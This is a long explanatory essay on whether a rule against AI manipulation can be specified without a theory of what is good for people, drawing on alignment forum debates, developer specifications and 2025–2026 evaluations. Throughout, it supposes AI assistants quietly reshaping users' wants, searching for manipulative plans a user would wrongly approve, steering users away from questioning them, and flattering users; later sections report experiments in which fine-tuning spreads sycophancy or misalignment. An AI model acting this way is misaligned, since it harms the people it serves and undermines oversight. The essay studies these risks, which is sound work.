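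Two readers of his review propose definitions that include a standard of good. One says persuasion is counsel if it is for the listener's good, manipulation if it harms the listener and benefits the speaker, and stupidity if it harms both. This reader measures good and harm by evolutionary fitness. That standard is short to state, but few people would want an assistant to persuade Nora to give up her novel and have more children. The other reader defines manipulation as leading someone away from a correct view of what is good. By this definition, a parent who talks a child out of taking drugs is not manipulating the child, even though the child wanted them.

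But people also recognise manipulation when they approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people would think him justified and still call it manipulation. In another version, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from going back. She benefits, and he is supporting her own decision, but it would have been better if he had found another way. Behaviour can also be bad without being manipulative, as when someone keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop.

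People therefore can't be going by approval alone. Approval is probably the main factor in doubtful cases such as the pig stories, where people who agree about everything the assistant did may still disagree about what to call it. Byrnes treats approval as one dimension of how people think about manipulation, alongside their intuitions about free will.

### Do we need only a theory of good reasoning?

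Most philosophers who write about manipulation avoid defining it as wrongful influence, and many define it by its effect on a person's reasoning. If such a definition worked, an agent could apply it without a view on how Nora should live. It would also add little to the clause, because any agent that learns about the world already needs standards for evidence and inference.

The simplest definition is that manipulation bypasses reason. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, for example, it would make them buy a drink without deliberating. To apply this definition, an agent would only need to understand how people deliberate, which is a matter of psychology. But a rule based on this definition would forbid very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten familiar tactics, such as nagging, guilt trips and exaggeration, and none of them bypasses deliberation completely.

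Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition also doesn't require a standard of what is good for people, and it covers Tomas's assistant if the assistant never tells him what the recordings of happy hummers are for. It doesn't cover nagging, because people notice when they are being nagged. An assistant could also comply with a rule based on this definition by announcing its plan every morning, and the recordings might influence Tomas just as much.

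A broader definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This includes the guilt trip, but also dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about texting while driving. Someone then has to decide which appeals to feeling are acceptable, which is close to the original question.

On Massimo Renzo's more careful account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she falls short. But there are several kinds of reasons, and the length of the clause depends heavily on which kind is meant. If Tomas's reasons are whatever would make his life go well, an agent can't identify them without a theory of the good life. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could say that Tomas has excellent reason to hum, and that the recordings help him see it. If his reasons are those that follow from his own aims, the agent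 can find them with the pointer it already has, and the recordings interfere because he aims to play the cello.

The version that relies only on a person's existing aims stops working when she acquires a new one. If Nora's aims have nothing to do with pigs, they give her no reason to care more about pigs and no reason not to. Reasons that follow from her aims can show that she has chosen a bad plan or drawn a bad inference, but they often can't show whether she should value something new for its own sake.

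Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention falls short if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. An agent can check whether a belief is false without knowing what anyone values, but it couldn't reliably apply the other ideals without a lot of information about human goals. Arbital's *Value-laden* calls such concepts value-laden. Its example is an AI that must cure cancer without important side effects, where people's values determine which side effects are important.

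But a value-laden rule isn't necessarily long. If the facts that matter to Nora's choice depend on what she cares about, the agent can learn what she cares about the same way it learns everything else she wants. The designer has to write down a standard only for the parts that don't depend on what Nora cares about, such as how guilty a person should feel about neglecting her mother.

Much also depends on whose ideals the definition uses. Anne Barnhill adds that the person being influenced must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, which brings in a standard of what is good for her. Claudia Mills instead says that a manipulator offers reasons he knows are bad. A designer could turn this into the rule "never offer a reason you think is bad" and would lose almost nothing by following it.

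That rule deals with lies and bad arguments, but it doesn't protect Tomas's wants. A deferring agent has no opinion about which wants are good, so it can't regard his new wish to hum as faulty. A rule against giving people wants the agent regards as faulty would therefore never apply. For the rule to apply, the designer would have to give the agent views about what people should want, which would make the agent partly a benefactor.

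Michael Klenk writes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account covers many clear cases but "fails where it matters most". He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method shows them reasons. This account fits artificial agents, since training can select for manipulative methods that nobody intended. To avoid negligence, an agent needn't care what people conclude, but it has to care whether it shows them reasons, and it still has to know which reasons count.

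Nagging and emotional blackmail work by pressure, so trickery doesn't explain what is wrong with them. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced. An agent could use the pointer to find out how unpleasant the patient finds this. The designer would have to specify how much pressure is too much and something about what people owe each other, since a friend may fairly tell you that she'll stop visiting if you keep insulting her. These are moral standards, but much narrower than a theory of the good life. A rule against pressure wouldn't help Nora on the sofa, because the assistant never makes it unpleasant for her to write.

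A designer might forbid both trickery and pressure, but Shlomo Cohen doubts that any such list of conditions can be complete. He thinks manipulation is a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary, and depends on features such as whether an influence exploits psychological weaknesses and has effects the target doesn't want. If he is right, manipulation may have no short and exact definition, but it doesn't follow that the concept contains a standard of what is good for people.

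Rules based on reasoning are therefore less demanding than a theory of the good life, and they cover many cases. They work less well when everything the agent says is true and welcome, nobody is under pressure, and the person still ends up wanting something else.

### Letting the person draw the line

Perhaps the agent doesn't need any theory, because Nora can say what she regards as manipulation. Seth Herd defends this view in comments on Byrnes's review. He agrees that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, since people don't have well-defined preferences about the long term. But he thinks people can make the judgement themselves, and that this would lead to a future they like a great deal, even if it isn't the one they would like most by some ideal measure.

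Herd distinguishes two designs. One is a value-aligned system, which has values of its own that its makers hope are good. Those values would have to include not doing anything to people that they themselves would consider manipulation. Herd calls this "a nontrivial addition" to wanting to do what people want. The makers would also have to make sure this value outweighed the system's other desires, perhaps even all of them together.

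The other design is a system whose main goal is to follow instructions. Its user can tell it not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases for her to decide. Herd thinks the rule then takes almost no extra work, because a system that aims to do as she says will also aim to avoid manipulating her, and will use all its intelligence to work out what she would object to. He also says that both designs need some extra work to get the rule, and that more of it falls on the user of an instruction-following system.

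The rule would require Nora's assistant to tell her, before the first pleasant evening, that it planned to have another series ready whenever one ended, and that she would probably lose interest in her novel. She would say no, and nobody would have had to define manipulation or decide whether writing is good for her.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the agent must contain a standard of good. Deference seemed simple to specify because the agent could refer to people's values without listing them, and Herd applies the same idea to the rule. If Nora has a standard for judging influences, the agent can refer to that too. The specification only has to add "by her own judgement", since the pointer already identifies her.

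A rule of this kind also fits individual people better than a general definition could. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that autonomous people wouldn't reject every manipulative influence. Her main example is courtship, which often involves some manipulation. Tomas might be glad if his assistant hid the television remote and pretended not to know where it was until he had practised. A rule based on his judgement would allow this if he had asked for it, but a general ban on deception would not.

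### Searching for influences that she would accept

The objection to Herd's proposal is that a powerful agent could find influences that Nora wouldn't recognise as manipulation. One commenter imagines an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies and is allowed to use any method that he wouldn't consider manipulative while it was happening. Looking at the situation from outside, he expects severe manipulation. He also expects that he would disagree once inside it, because the AI would have picked its methods to get his agreement.

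A more powerful agent is more likely to find a manipulative plan that a person would wrongly accept. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Nora would wrongly accept one in a million manipulative plans. A weak assistant that considers ten such plans has about one chance in 100,000 of finding one she would accept. An assistant that searches ten million will find about ten. If it then picks whichever accepted plan makes her want television most, it will probably pick one of those. If Nora were a hundred times more careful, the assistant could still find about ten by searching a hundred times as many plans.

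Herd answers that Nora could ask the system. If an honest system admits that it will keep presenting futures in ways that make pink ponies look wonderful, she can tell it to stop. If it honestly talks her into a future she would now reject, he thinks she must actually like that future a lot. The commenter replies that the system could steer her away from asking, or arrange for somebody else to ask. It could also choose its plans so that the honest answer sounded harmless. The commenter has real systems in mind too, since current training methods probably give an AI some desire for positive feedback.

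Herd and the commenter are partly talking about different agents. Herd means a system that sincerely aims to avoid whatever Nora would consider manipulation, and such a system would have to deceive itself to get around its own rule. The commenter means a system with some other goal, which treats the rule as an obstacle. A system won't search for a way past Nora's judgement if no part of it gains from changing what she wants.

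But an assistant that defers under the updating objective does gain from changing her wants. One of those wants is not to be manipulated, so the assistant can score better by weakening it. It might persuade her over several months that only lies count as manipulation, and she would then approve of the series and the sofa. Adding her instruction to the list of things she wants is not enough. The instruction has to restrict how the assistant pursues everything else on the list, and the assistant must not be able to gain by changing it.

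Byrnes has a similar worry about an AI that learns to judge influences as people do. People's judgement and culture can shift. An AI that wanted paperclips, and also wanted to follow norms and avoid manipulation, might gradually move the norms towards paperclips while seeing everything it said as helpful advice.

### Asking beforehand

The obvious protection is to use the judgement Nora makes before the assistant influences her. Byrnes says the judgement should be made beforehand because a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed. Herd similarly thinks that an agent aligned with what someone will value in the future has almost unlimited freedom to force her into that outcome.

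"Beforehand" can mean before the whole course of influence or before each part of it. Suppose the assistant asks Nora every month, and she accepts any plan that lowers her interest in writing by up to 3 points out of 100. After two years she may have accepted a fall of 72 points, which she would have refused at the start. Asking her only once, about the whole two years, prevents this, but it requires her to judge experiences she can't yet imagine. Tomas, for example, might have refused to become a composer if anyone had asked him before he wrote his first piece.

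People deal with this partly by consenting to a kind of influence, such as therapy, without knowing its result. Another of Byrnes's commenters suggests that people can sometimes work out which influences they would approve of afterwards and consent to those in advance. That would allow some changes that a cautious person would otherwise refuse.

But we can't define manipulation by consent alone. In medical ethics, consent obtained by manipulation is commonly thought to be invalid, so a definition based on valid consent would be circular. Nora could break the circle by giving her first consent before the assistant arrives, perhaps after talking to friends, but the assistant would already have influenced her by the time she gave any later consent. The way it worded the question would matter too, as it does when the surgeon chooses between talking about survival and talking about death. A rule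 about honest reasoning helps here because it can govern how the assistant describes a plan, even if it can't determine which plans are good.

A designer could also rely on second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as Tomas's wish to change his mind only through experience or argument. Some philosophers hold that a desire is truly a person's own if she wants to have it on reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such hierarchical accounts of autonomy content-neutral because they set no limits on what a person may want, which makes them attractive for a short clause. But second-order preferences can also change under influence, as Parfit's global desires can, so the designer again has to choose when to ask about them.

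People's views on how they should change may also result from earlier mistreatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses people who defer excessively to others, and people who unconsciously adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions. A woman might be brought up to believe that a wife should want whatever her husband wants, and be certain of this long before she uses an assistant. If she then asks the assistant to talk her out of any wish her husband dislikes, she would judge that to be counsel.

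Philosophers who want to say that her request isn't autonomous have two main options. Substantive accounts of autonomy restrict what an autonomous person can want or the conditions in which she can live, so they come closer to a standard of what is good for people. On procedural accounts, only how she came to her view matters. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends the procedural approach, provided that it takes into account the past, present and future conditions in which a choice arises. Including those conditions makes the clause longer but doesn't require a list of acceptable ways to live.

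Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that if autonomy requires social conditions that meet a moral standard, using it to limit paternalism leads to perverse conclusions. For example, if only autonomous choices are protected from interference, oppressed people lose this protection because they are oppressed. An assistant whose rule included this moral requirement would have more licence to override the deferential wife than to override her husband.

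### The weakest step

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a standard of what is good for people can separate counsel from manipulation. Rules about honesty, evidence and pressure can separate them in many cases without such a standard, and people's own judgement can do so in many more. The conclusion also assumes that an agent has to contain any standard it uses. If the standard is Nora's, the agent can refer to it, and the designer doesn't need to use bits to specify its content.

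The argument is right that the clause needs some standard, and a stronger agent needs a more detailed one. For an assistant that can only book lessons and suggest television series, "ask her first and tell her the truth" may be enough. For an agent that can predict Nora's answer to any question, the designer has to specify when her judgement counts, what she must know, and which earlier influences disqualify it. Idealised preferences require the same kind of choices, but the clause probably requires fewer, because the designer needs only Nora's verdict on an influence, not everything she would want after years of reflection. The clause could still take far more than ten bits, though none of this makes C as long as B.

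One of Byrnes's commenters would accept a rule against manipulation even if it turned out to be nearly "alignment-complete", or about as hard to get right as alignment itself. On that view, other safety methods may still depend on the rule, but it is not a shortcut to alignment.

The argument is strongest for changes in what people value for its own sake, when they couldn't have judged the change beforehand and nobody deceives or pressures them. If Nora has never thought about pigs, she may have no view on whether the stories would change her for the better. A designer can easily forbid all such changes, but then the assistant will never tell her the stories. If the designer wants the assistant to tell her the stories only when they would change her for the better, the assistant needs a standard of what is good for her.

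## Does a system that learned from people get the rule cheaply?

Nora's assistant may have learned much of that standard before anyone tries to write one for it. A language model learns by predicting text, including novels about seducers, court rulings on undue influence, and letters to advice columns from people who can't tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating them. A model that predicts such text well must have learned a good deal about where people draw the line between advice and manipulation.

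For a system like this, the relevant length of the non-manipulation clause is the number of bits it adds to what the system already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant has learned a million concepts. Picking out one of them takes about twenty bits, however many books went into learning it. If people use the word "manipulation" for sixteen importantly different ideas, picking the right one takes another four bits, for a total of twenty-four, far fewer than a definition from scratch would take.

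The clause is this easy to specify only if one of the sixteen ideas is right, stays right as the assistant becomes more capable, and affects what the assistant does. A con man usually understands manipulation better than his victims do, which is part of why he is good at it.

### Many ways to care about what someone wants

In 2023 Soares and Christiano argued online about whether a powerful AI would care about people even slightly. Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight, possibly tiny, to the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Soares thought the word had too many other connotations and called this pseudokindness. He granted that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to it in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

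Soares doubted that an AI would satisfy people's preferences in the right way. To satisfy Nora's preferences, an AI could grant her wishes, go by what she says or does, or work out what she would want after long reflection. If it met a baby, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares accepted that a capable AI could work out which of these approaches people would choose, but he argued that the AI's own care could take any of these forms and that only a narrow part of the range is acceptable.

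If one form of care in a thousand is acceptable and all are equally likely, specifying an acceptable one takes about ten bits. But a system that learned from people may not start with all of them equally likely. If its training gives half the weight to the form of care that people ordinarily practise, specifying that form takes one bit, even though there are 999 others. So the number of possible forms doesn't by itself determine how many bits the clause takes.

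Christiano replied that respecting someone's preferences ordinarily involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, so an agent can avoid doing something terrible to people without working out what they would want on reflection. A helper who sees that people really dislike its help tries something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might "help" people in ways most people would find as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual.

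He also gave reasons to expect some kindness from AI systems in particular. Developers train them to imitate people who are known to be kind, and kindness to people is a good strategy during training. He conceded that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training included enough cases where kindness was a serious liability. Training on user ratings can produce such cases, as it did when Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded a model for harmful encouragement.

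Trying something else works only if the recipient objects. Soares imagined creatures with inconsistent preferences who endorse every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He also thought people could easily ruin themselves if they got power before wisdom. A teenager with a foolish philosophy might permanently commit himself to it. Another participant asked why a worried helper wouldn't leave such people alone. Someone else suggested doing that as a first approximation and then working out which outside influences are appropriate for a particular person, though that second step amounts to writing the non-manipulation clause.

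Christiano and Soares disagreed more about extinction than about manipulation, since both took seriously an AI that has some concern for people and still changes them to suit itself. Christiano argued against the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms, but he found it quite plausible that it would care about them in a way that conflicted with their own preferences. Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with unplanned goals would keep people alive and warp them, and gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand.

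Carlsmith's essay on being nice to agents with different values gives a fuller account of the ordinary respect that Christiano had in mind. A nice agent responds directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. Respect also involves boundaries. In a liberal society, a neighbour who fills his garage with paperclips is using his own space and resources, and others should mostly leave him alone even if they think it's a waste. A person's wants seem to belong to her at least as much as her garage does, so a rule about boundaries might cover manipulation too.

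Carlsmith says such an ethic has to deal with very messy questions, such as when something becomes someone's own and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. He doesn't claim that it is settled, or natural enough for many different agents to arrive at it independently. A system that learned from people doesn't have to arrive at it independently, since it has read what they wrote about property, privacy and consent. But people have written much less about who may change a person's wants, and how, than about who may enter her house.

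Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a narrow target in 2025, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95 per cent of the time needn't be 95 per cent nice, because it might behave that way for many different reasons. To illustrate how much can depend on one missing preference, they describe an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this to happen.

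Preferences also interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably still change it if they could, for instance by anaesthetising animals that larvae are eating alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that wanted to preserve people would likewise want to change them in some ways. They also doubt that an AI will come to care about things just because it has read about them. The training text certainly contains the idea of free people getting what they want, but they suspect that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. If so, a learned concept of manipulation makes the rule simple to state but doesn't give the AI a reason to follow it.

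A commenter on related arguments about niceness gave another reason human care may be a poor precedent. The commenter argued that people learned to care well for each other over thousands of years because those they cared for badly could object and often make them change. On this view, a medieval person with superhuman power would probably have made his loved ones miserable. The commenter expects people affected by an AI to have less opportunity to correct it.

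A model can still learn a lot from the written record of those objections, and a developer can retrain it when users complain. But this corrects only the harms that people notice. Someone who dislikes an assistant's bossy manner will say so, but Tomas is happy and will give it five stars.

### A concept with a mistaken theory behind it

Even if a system learns exactly what people mean by manipulation, the concept may stop working as the system improves. The reason, according to Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, is that the everyday concept relies on the idea of a will without causes. He traces this idea to people's tendency to treat unpredictability as a property of the thing they can't predict. If they can't predict a thing's movements but can predict where those movements will lead, they say it wants something. For example, someone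 watching a friend drink coffee can't predict exactly how the friend's hand will reach the mug, but knows that she will take a sip.

Explaining a want therefore seems to make it less the person's own. Byrnes mentions ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases. Someone who knows that ghrelin is making him want lunch may feel partly controlled by it. A choice also seems less like the person's own the better an observer can predict it.

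Suppose we measure how far a yes-or-no choice is Nora's own by how uncertain the assistant is about it, a crude measure that Byrnes doesn't propose. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure what she will do, its uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and if it is 99 per cent sure, 0.08 bits. Now suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she will stay at home if it tells her the shop is closed, and 99 per cent sure that she will want paperclips if it shows her the advertisement. Both choices get 0.08 bits, so the measure doesn't distinguish informing her from brainwashing her.

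Byrnes suspects that very competent AIs will see people roughly as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, without considering what the rocks would have done of their own free will. He compares the everyday concept of manipulation to the impression that the moon follows him when he walks at night. He could have this impression and still work at NASA, because he would use physics to plan a flight to the moon. Likewise, an AI that planned with accurate models of people might keep the concept of manipulation without using it for anything important.

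The concept might still be useful for a while. Byrnes considers the possibility that an early AI would develop the same intuitions about free will as people and could accomplish a lot with them, perhaps enough to end the period of greatest danger. After all, people have built science and governments with these intuitions.

A commenter objects that wanting needn't be mysterious. In control theory, a system controls for something if it pushes an error towards zero, as a thermostat does with temperature. We can ask what caused it to do this without denying that it does. Byrnes agrees that an exact concept may overlap with a muddled one, and sees no point in arguing over which is the real one. But he doesn't think we can take for granted that an exact version of "manipulation" exists. He is sure that socks are real, though he can't define a sock mathematically, but he isn't sure that manipulation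 is real.

His argument seems stronger against people's explanation of manipulation than against their judgements about it. Many people believe that all their choices have causes and still resent being tricked as much as anyone. A system that learned from human text has learned both the judgements and the explanation, and it could keep making the judgements after giving up the explanation, at least in familiar cases. But a powerful system would also find ways of influencing people that nobody has written about, and the old judgements can't settle those cases unless something extends them. Byrnes explicitly leaves open whether learning people's judgements would be enough for language models.

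A participant in the 2023 exchange had a similar worry about kindness. People once thought it important to honour the gods who lived in the sky. Most of those who stopped did so because they came to think there were no such gods, not because they became less considerate. He thought an AI with better concepts might similarly conclude that there are no such things as "the preferences of existing weak agents".

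Another participant replied that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it found horrifying. The answer was that the AI's reflection might horrify only us, never the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that even if an early AI did aim to do what people mean, the aim mostly wouldn't survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

### Whether every capable mind needs such a rule

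Even if the everyday concept of manipulation fails, capable systems might discover an exact one for themselves. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses "True Name" for a definition exact enough to keep its intended meaning however hard a system optimises for it. Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would help in practice. Wentworth thinks it may have one, arguing from how general intelligence works.

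Wentworth starts from the observation that problems divide into smaller problems, so a natural design for a general intelligence is a problem-solver that hands parts of its task to copies of itself. To plan a dinner, one copy might work on the menu and another on the shopping. The shopping copy could do better at its own task if it got the others to work on shopping too. If copies often did this, the system would keep losing track of its goal, and nobody would call it very intelligent. So in a system that works, something must stop the copies from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which people may already use without understanding it. He calls the argument frustratingly non-constructive, because we can't learn from it what the rule is.

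If he is right, every capable AI already contains a rule against manipulation, and a designer would only have to point to it. Byrnes answers with the example of a wet wool sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes to look nice. Only the hottest dryer setting would dry it in time, and that would shrink it. He doesn't solve the problem by deleting his goal of looking nice, and he thinks this is because no separate part of his mind handles the drying. He keeps the evening in mind while he dries the sweater, as a person examining one corner of a large painting keeps the rest of it in mind. For AI, this would just mean the usual plan, in which the AI keeps its supervisor's preferences in mind and drops any idea that would bother her.

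Wentworth replies that the planner in charge of drying the sweater would draw attention away from the other goal rather than delete it, since deleting it wouldn't help dry the sweater. He points out that people do often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes accepts this but thinks people later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn to do better.

Other commenters doubt that Wentworth's puzzle arises only in minds with separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food might tie a string around his finger to remind his later self, but he wouldn't make himself vomit to make his later self hungrier so that he buys more. Both plans would influence what he does later, but only the string seems like one that anyone would seriously consider. Another commenter suggests that the mind describes each small problem in limited terms, so when we plan a trip to the shops, the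 options include turning left at the lights but not brainwashing ourselves to want only to shop.

Another suggestion is that general reasoners would learn to protect themselves from strange inputs that overwrite their goals, but stay open to evidence and disagreement because these are useful. The influences that still worked would then look much like ordinary argument. This reply comes closest to describing the line between counsel and manipulation, but it covers only reasoners that can find and repair their own weaknesses, which people can do only to a limited extent.

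Even a rule that every capable mind needs might not protect people. The copies in Wentworth's system leave each other's subgoals alone because they all serve the same overall goal, but Nora's wish to write a novel needn't serve any goal of her assistant's. Byrnes makes a similar point about a proposal from the researcher Jacob Cannell, which Byrnes takes to mean that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend the same protection to people. An AI that wants paperclips would avoid changes to its goal simply because they would lead to fewer paperclips, whereas people are still finding out what they want and object to manipulation partly because it interferes with that process.

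A rule taken from such an AI's internals might therefore protect the wrong thing. It would require a goal to stay the same unless whoever assigned it changed it. Nobody assigned Tomas his wish to play the cello, so the rule might keep him playing the cello when he would rather compose.

### What developers write down

Developers already use short rules that rely on what a model has learned. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Its main rule on manipulation, about sixty words long, is that Claude should rely only on "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence and giving good arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must never use persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases".

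The rule is sixty words long, so at a generous ten bits a word it takes 600 bits. It can be this short because words like "legitimate" and "relevant" stand for distinctions that a model learns from human text. A system that knew only arithmetic could store the same words but couldn't use them to decide how to treat anybody.

The rule clearly allows the news about the paper shop, and it presumably forbids the paperclip advertisement, which must exploit some weakness if everyone who watches it wants a world of paperclips. The pig stories are harder to judge. They appeal to Nora's feelings in a way that is accurate, and relevant if she is deciding what to eat. But Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that it could have an outsized effect on society. The constitution doesn't specify how to balance these points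 in her case, so Claude would have to use its judgement.

Anthropic relies on that judgement in easier cases too. Its rules on deception forbid creating false impressions through "selective emphasis". But suppose someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness. Anthropic suggests that Claude could point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. Claude is therefore supposed to choose what to emphasise, so long as it doesn't mislead. Most people would see the difference between this and deception, but writing down exactly what it is would take a long time.

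The constitution defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and doesn't mention wants. The assistant that gets Nora onto the sofa never tries to convince her of anything, and she deliberates every evening about what to watch. Anthropic's rule against hidden agendas seems to cover that case better than its rule against manipulation.

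Anthropic says it prefers broad principles to specific rules because a model may apply rules badly in situations that nobody anticipated, even though rules can make it more predictable and easier to test. The company therefore reserves absolute prohibitions for a few high-stakes behaviours. Dishonesty in general isn't absolutely prohibited, although Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule.

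OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which covers conflicting instructions, honesty, sensitive topics and much else. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), an October 2025 update added a section called "respect real-world ties". This is relevant to preference manipulation because several studies have found that talking to an AI can make people want to talk to it more.

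The Future of Life Institute also objects that Anthropic lets the AI decide how to balance its principles instead of explicitly specifying what it should do when values conflict. The objection predates the January 2026 version of the constitution, but it applies to any short rule that relies on a learned concept. If a model's concept differs slightly from the developer's, nobody can see the difference by reading the rule.

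Models do differ in such cases. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave twelve leading models from four companies scenarios in which they had to trade one value against another, such as social equity against business effectiveness. The values came from a list of 3,307 that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations. That list contains about 5.5 million pairs, too many for any developer to rank in writing. The models behaved differently in a large number of cases. The comparison didn't focus on manipulation, and models from different companies also had different instructions and training. But it suggests that learning from much the same human text needn't give models the same priorities.

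### From knowing the rule to following it

OpenAI tested how often its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 prompts on 225 of the document's clauses (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, March 2026). GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and scores of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

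So GPT-5 Thinking was also grading its own answers, and it marked about 11 per cent of them as non-compliant. It could apparently recognise its own violations. Part of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because the grader had the Spec and a short rubric to consult. Still, the result shows that a model that can judge an answer won't necessarily give a good one.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it matters in real use. There are 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. The prompts also describe simple everyday situations and aren't designed to trick the model, so the results don't measure how it behaves when someone tries to trick it.

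*Conduct Under Pressure* was designed to test exactly that.

Its full account, *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), describes scenes in which a user pushes sixty language models over four increasingly insistent messages. Each scene has a position the model should keep, and the researchers recorded whether it did. In one scene, most current models warned the user twice and then apologised for the warning. Many people would find this reasonable, as the researchers point out. The positions are also the researchers' own, not taken from any developer's policy.

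The researchers chose six of the nine scenes because a trial group of models had responded to them differently, so the test can show differences between models, but we can't use it to estimate how often models give in overall. Giving in to a user also isn't manipulation, and an agent that defers to people should often give in. The danger for someone like Nora is that an assistant might stop giving her unwelcome advice because she pushes back, and keep giving her whatever she enjoys.

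*CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation more directly by measuring manipulative strategies in long conversations. In one part, the researchers gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Prompts that pushed it towards a harmful goal raised its score for fostering dependency by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. Prompts with benign guidance lowered these scores by 1.41 and 1.03.

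A few sentences were therefore enough to change how the model treated people, as we would expect if it had already learned the relevant concepts. But a few other sentences had the opposite effect. Benign guidance also increased some milder strategies, such as obfuscation and tactical deception. The researchers think this may reflect more cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. Another possibility is that a rule against the obvious strategies pushes a model towards less obvious ones.

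*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes how to run such tests with real people. Participants talk to a model that either has or hasn't received explicit steering, and a comparison group uses no AI. The researchers measure changes in belief and whether people will sign a petition or give money. They also check the conversations for eight kinds of manipulative behaviour, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. This should catch much of what people usually call manipulation. But Nora's assistant could have another good series ready every evening without doing any of the eight.

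Developers have also tested each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic examined OpenAI's models alongside its own and found none egregiously misaligned, but all of them showed concerning behaviour in simulated settings. The researchers couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, so they offered broad impressions rather than precise comparisons.

### How far a trained disposition spreads

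A designer might not have to train a model separately to avoid each kind of manipulation. If the model treats "someone who doesn't manipulate people" as a single character, training it to act that way in a few situations might change how it acts in many others. Researchers have studied this kind of spread mostly with bad behaviour, by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) and then testing it on unrelated subjects. The most worrying result is called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general.

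*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models on one subject to act as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character (one that confidently makes things up). The traits also appeared when the researchers asked about subjects outside the training data, including health, careers and car maintenance. The sycophantic and hallucinating characters appeared much more strongly than the evil one.

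This gives some support to the idea that general dispositions are easy to learn, but sycophancy is also one way deference goes wrong. If a model learns from users' ratings to flatter them about their poems, it may also flatter them about their health. A model can apparently learn the wrong version of deference as a single trait, as easily as we might hope it would learn the right one.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread follows a fairly regular pattern. They compared how often a model shows a trained persona on the subject of its training (p_in) with how often it shows it elsewhere (p_out). Across many training settings, the two rates approximately satisfied

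Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and a and b are constants. Models from the Qwen and Llama families, of different sizes, fell on roughly the same line.

Suppose that a = −1 and b = 1, which are invented values. A model that shows the persona 84 per cent of the time on the training subject then shows it 50 per cent of the time on other subjects. If weaker training reduces the first rate to 50 per cent, the second falls to 16 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along the line, so when these changes reduce the spread to other subjects, they do so mainly because the model has learned less.

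Training different layers of the network could change the slope. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers made the line shallower. With b = 0.5 in the invented example, the model shows the persona 84 per cent of the time on the training subject but only 31 per cent elsewhere. How general a disposition becomes therefore depends partly on how developers train it, not just on how simple it is to describe.

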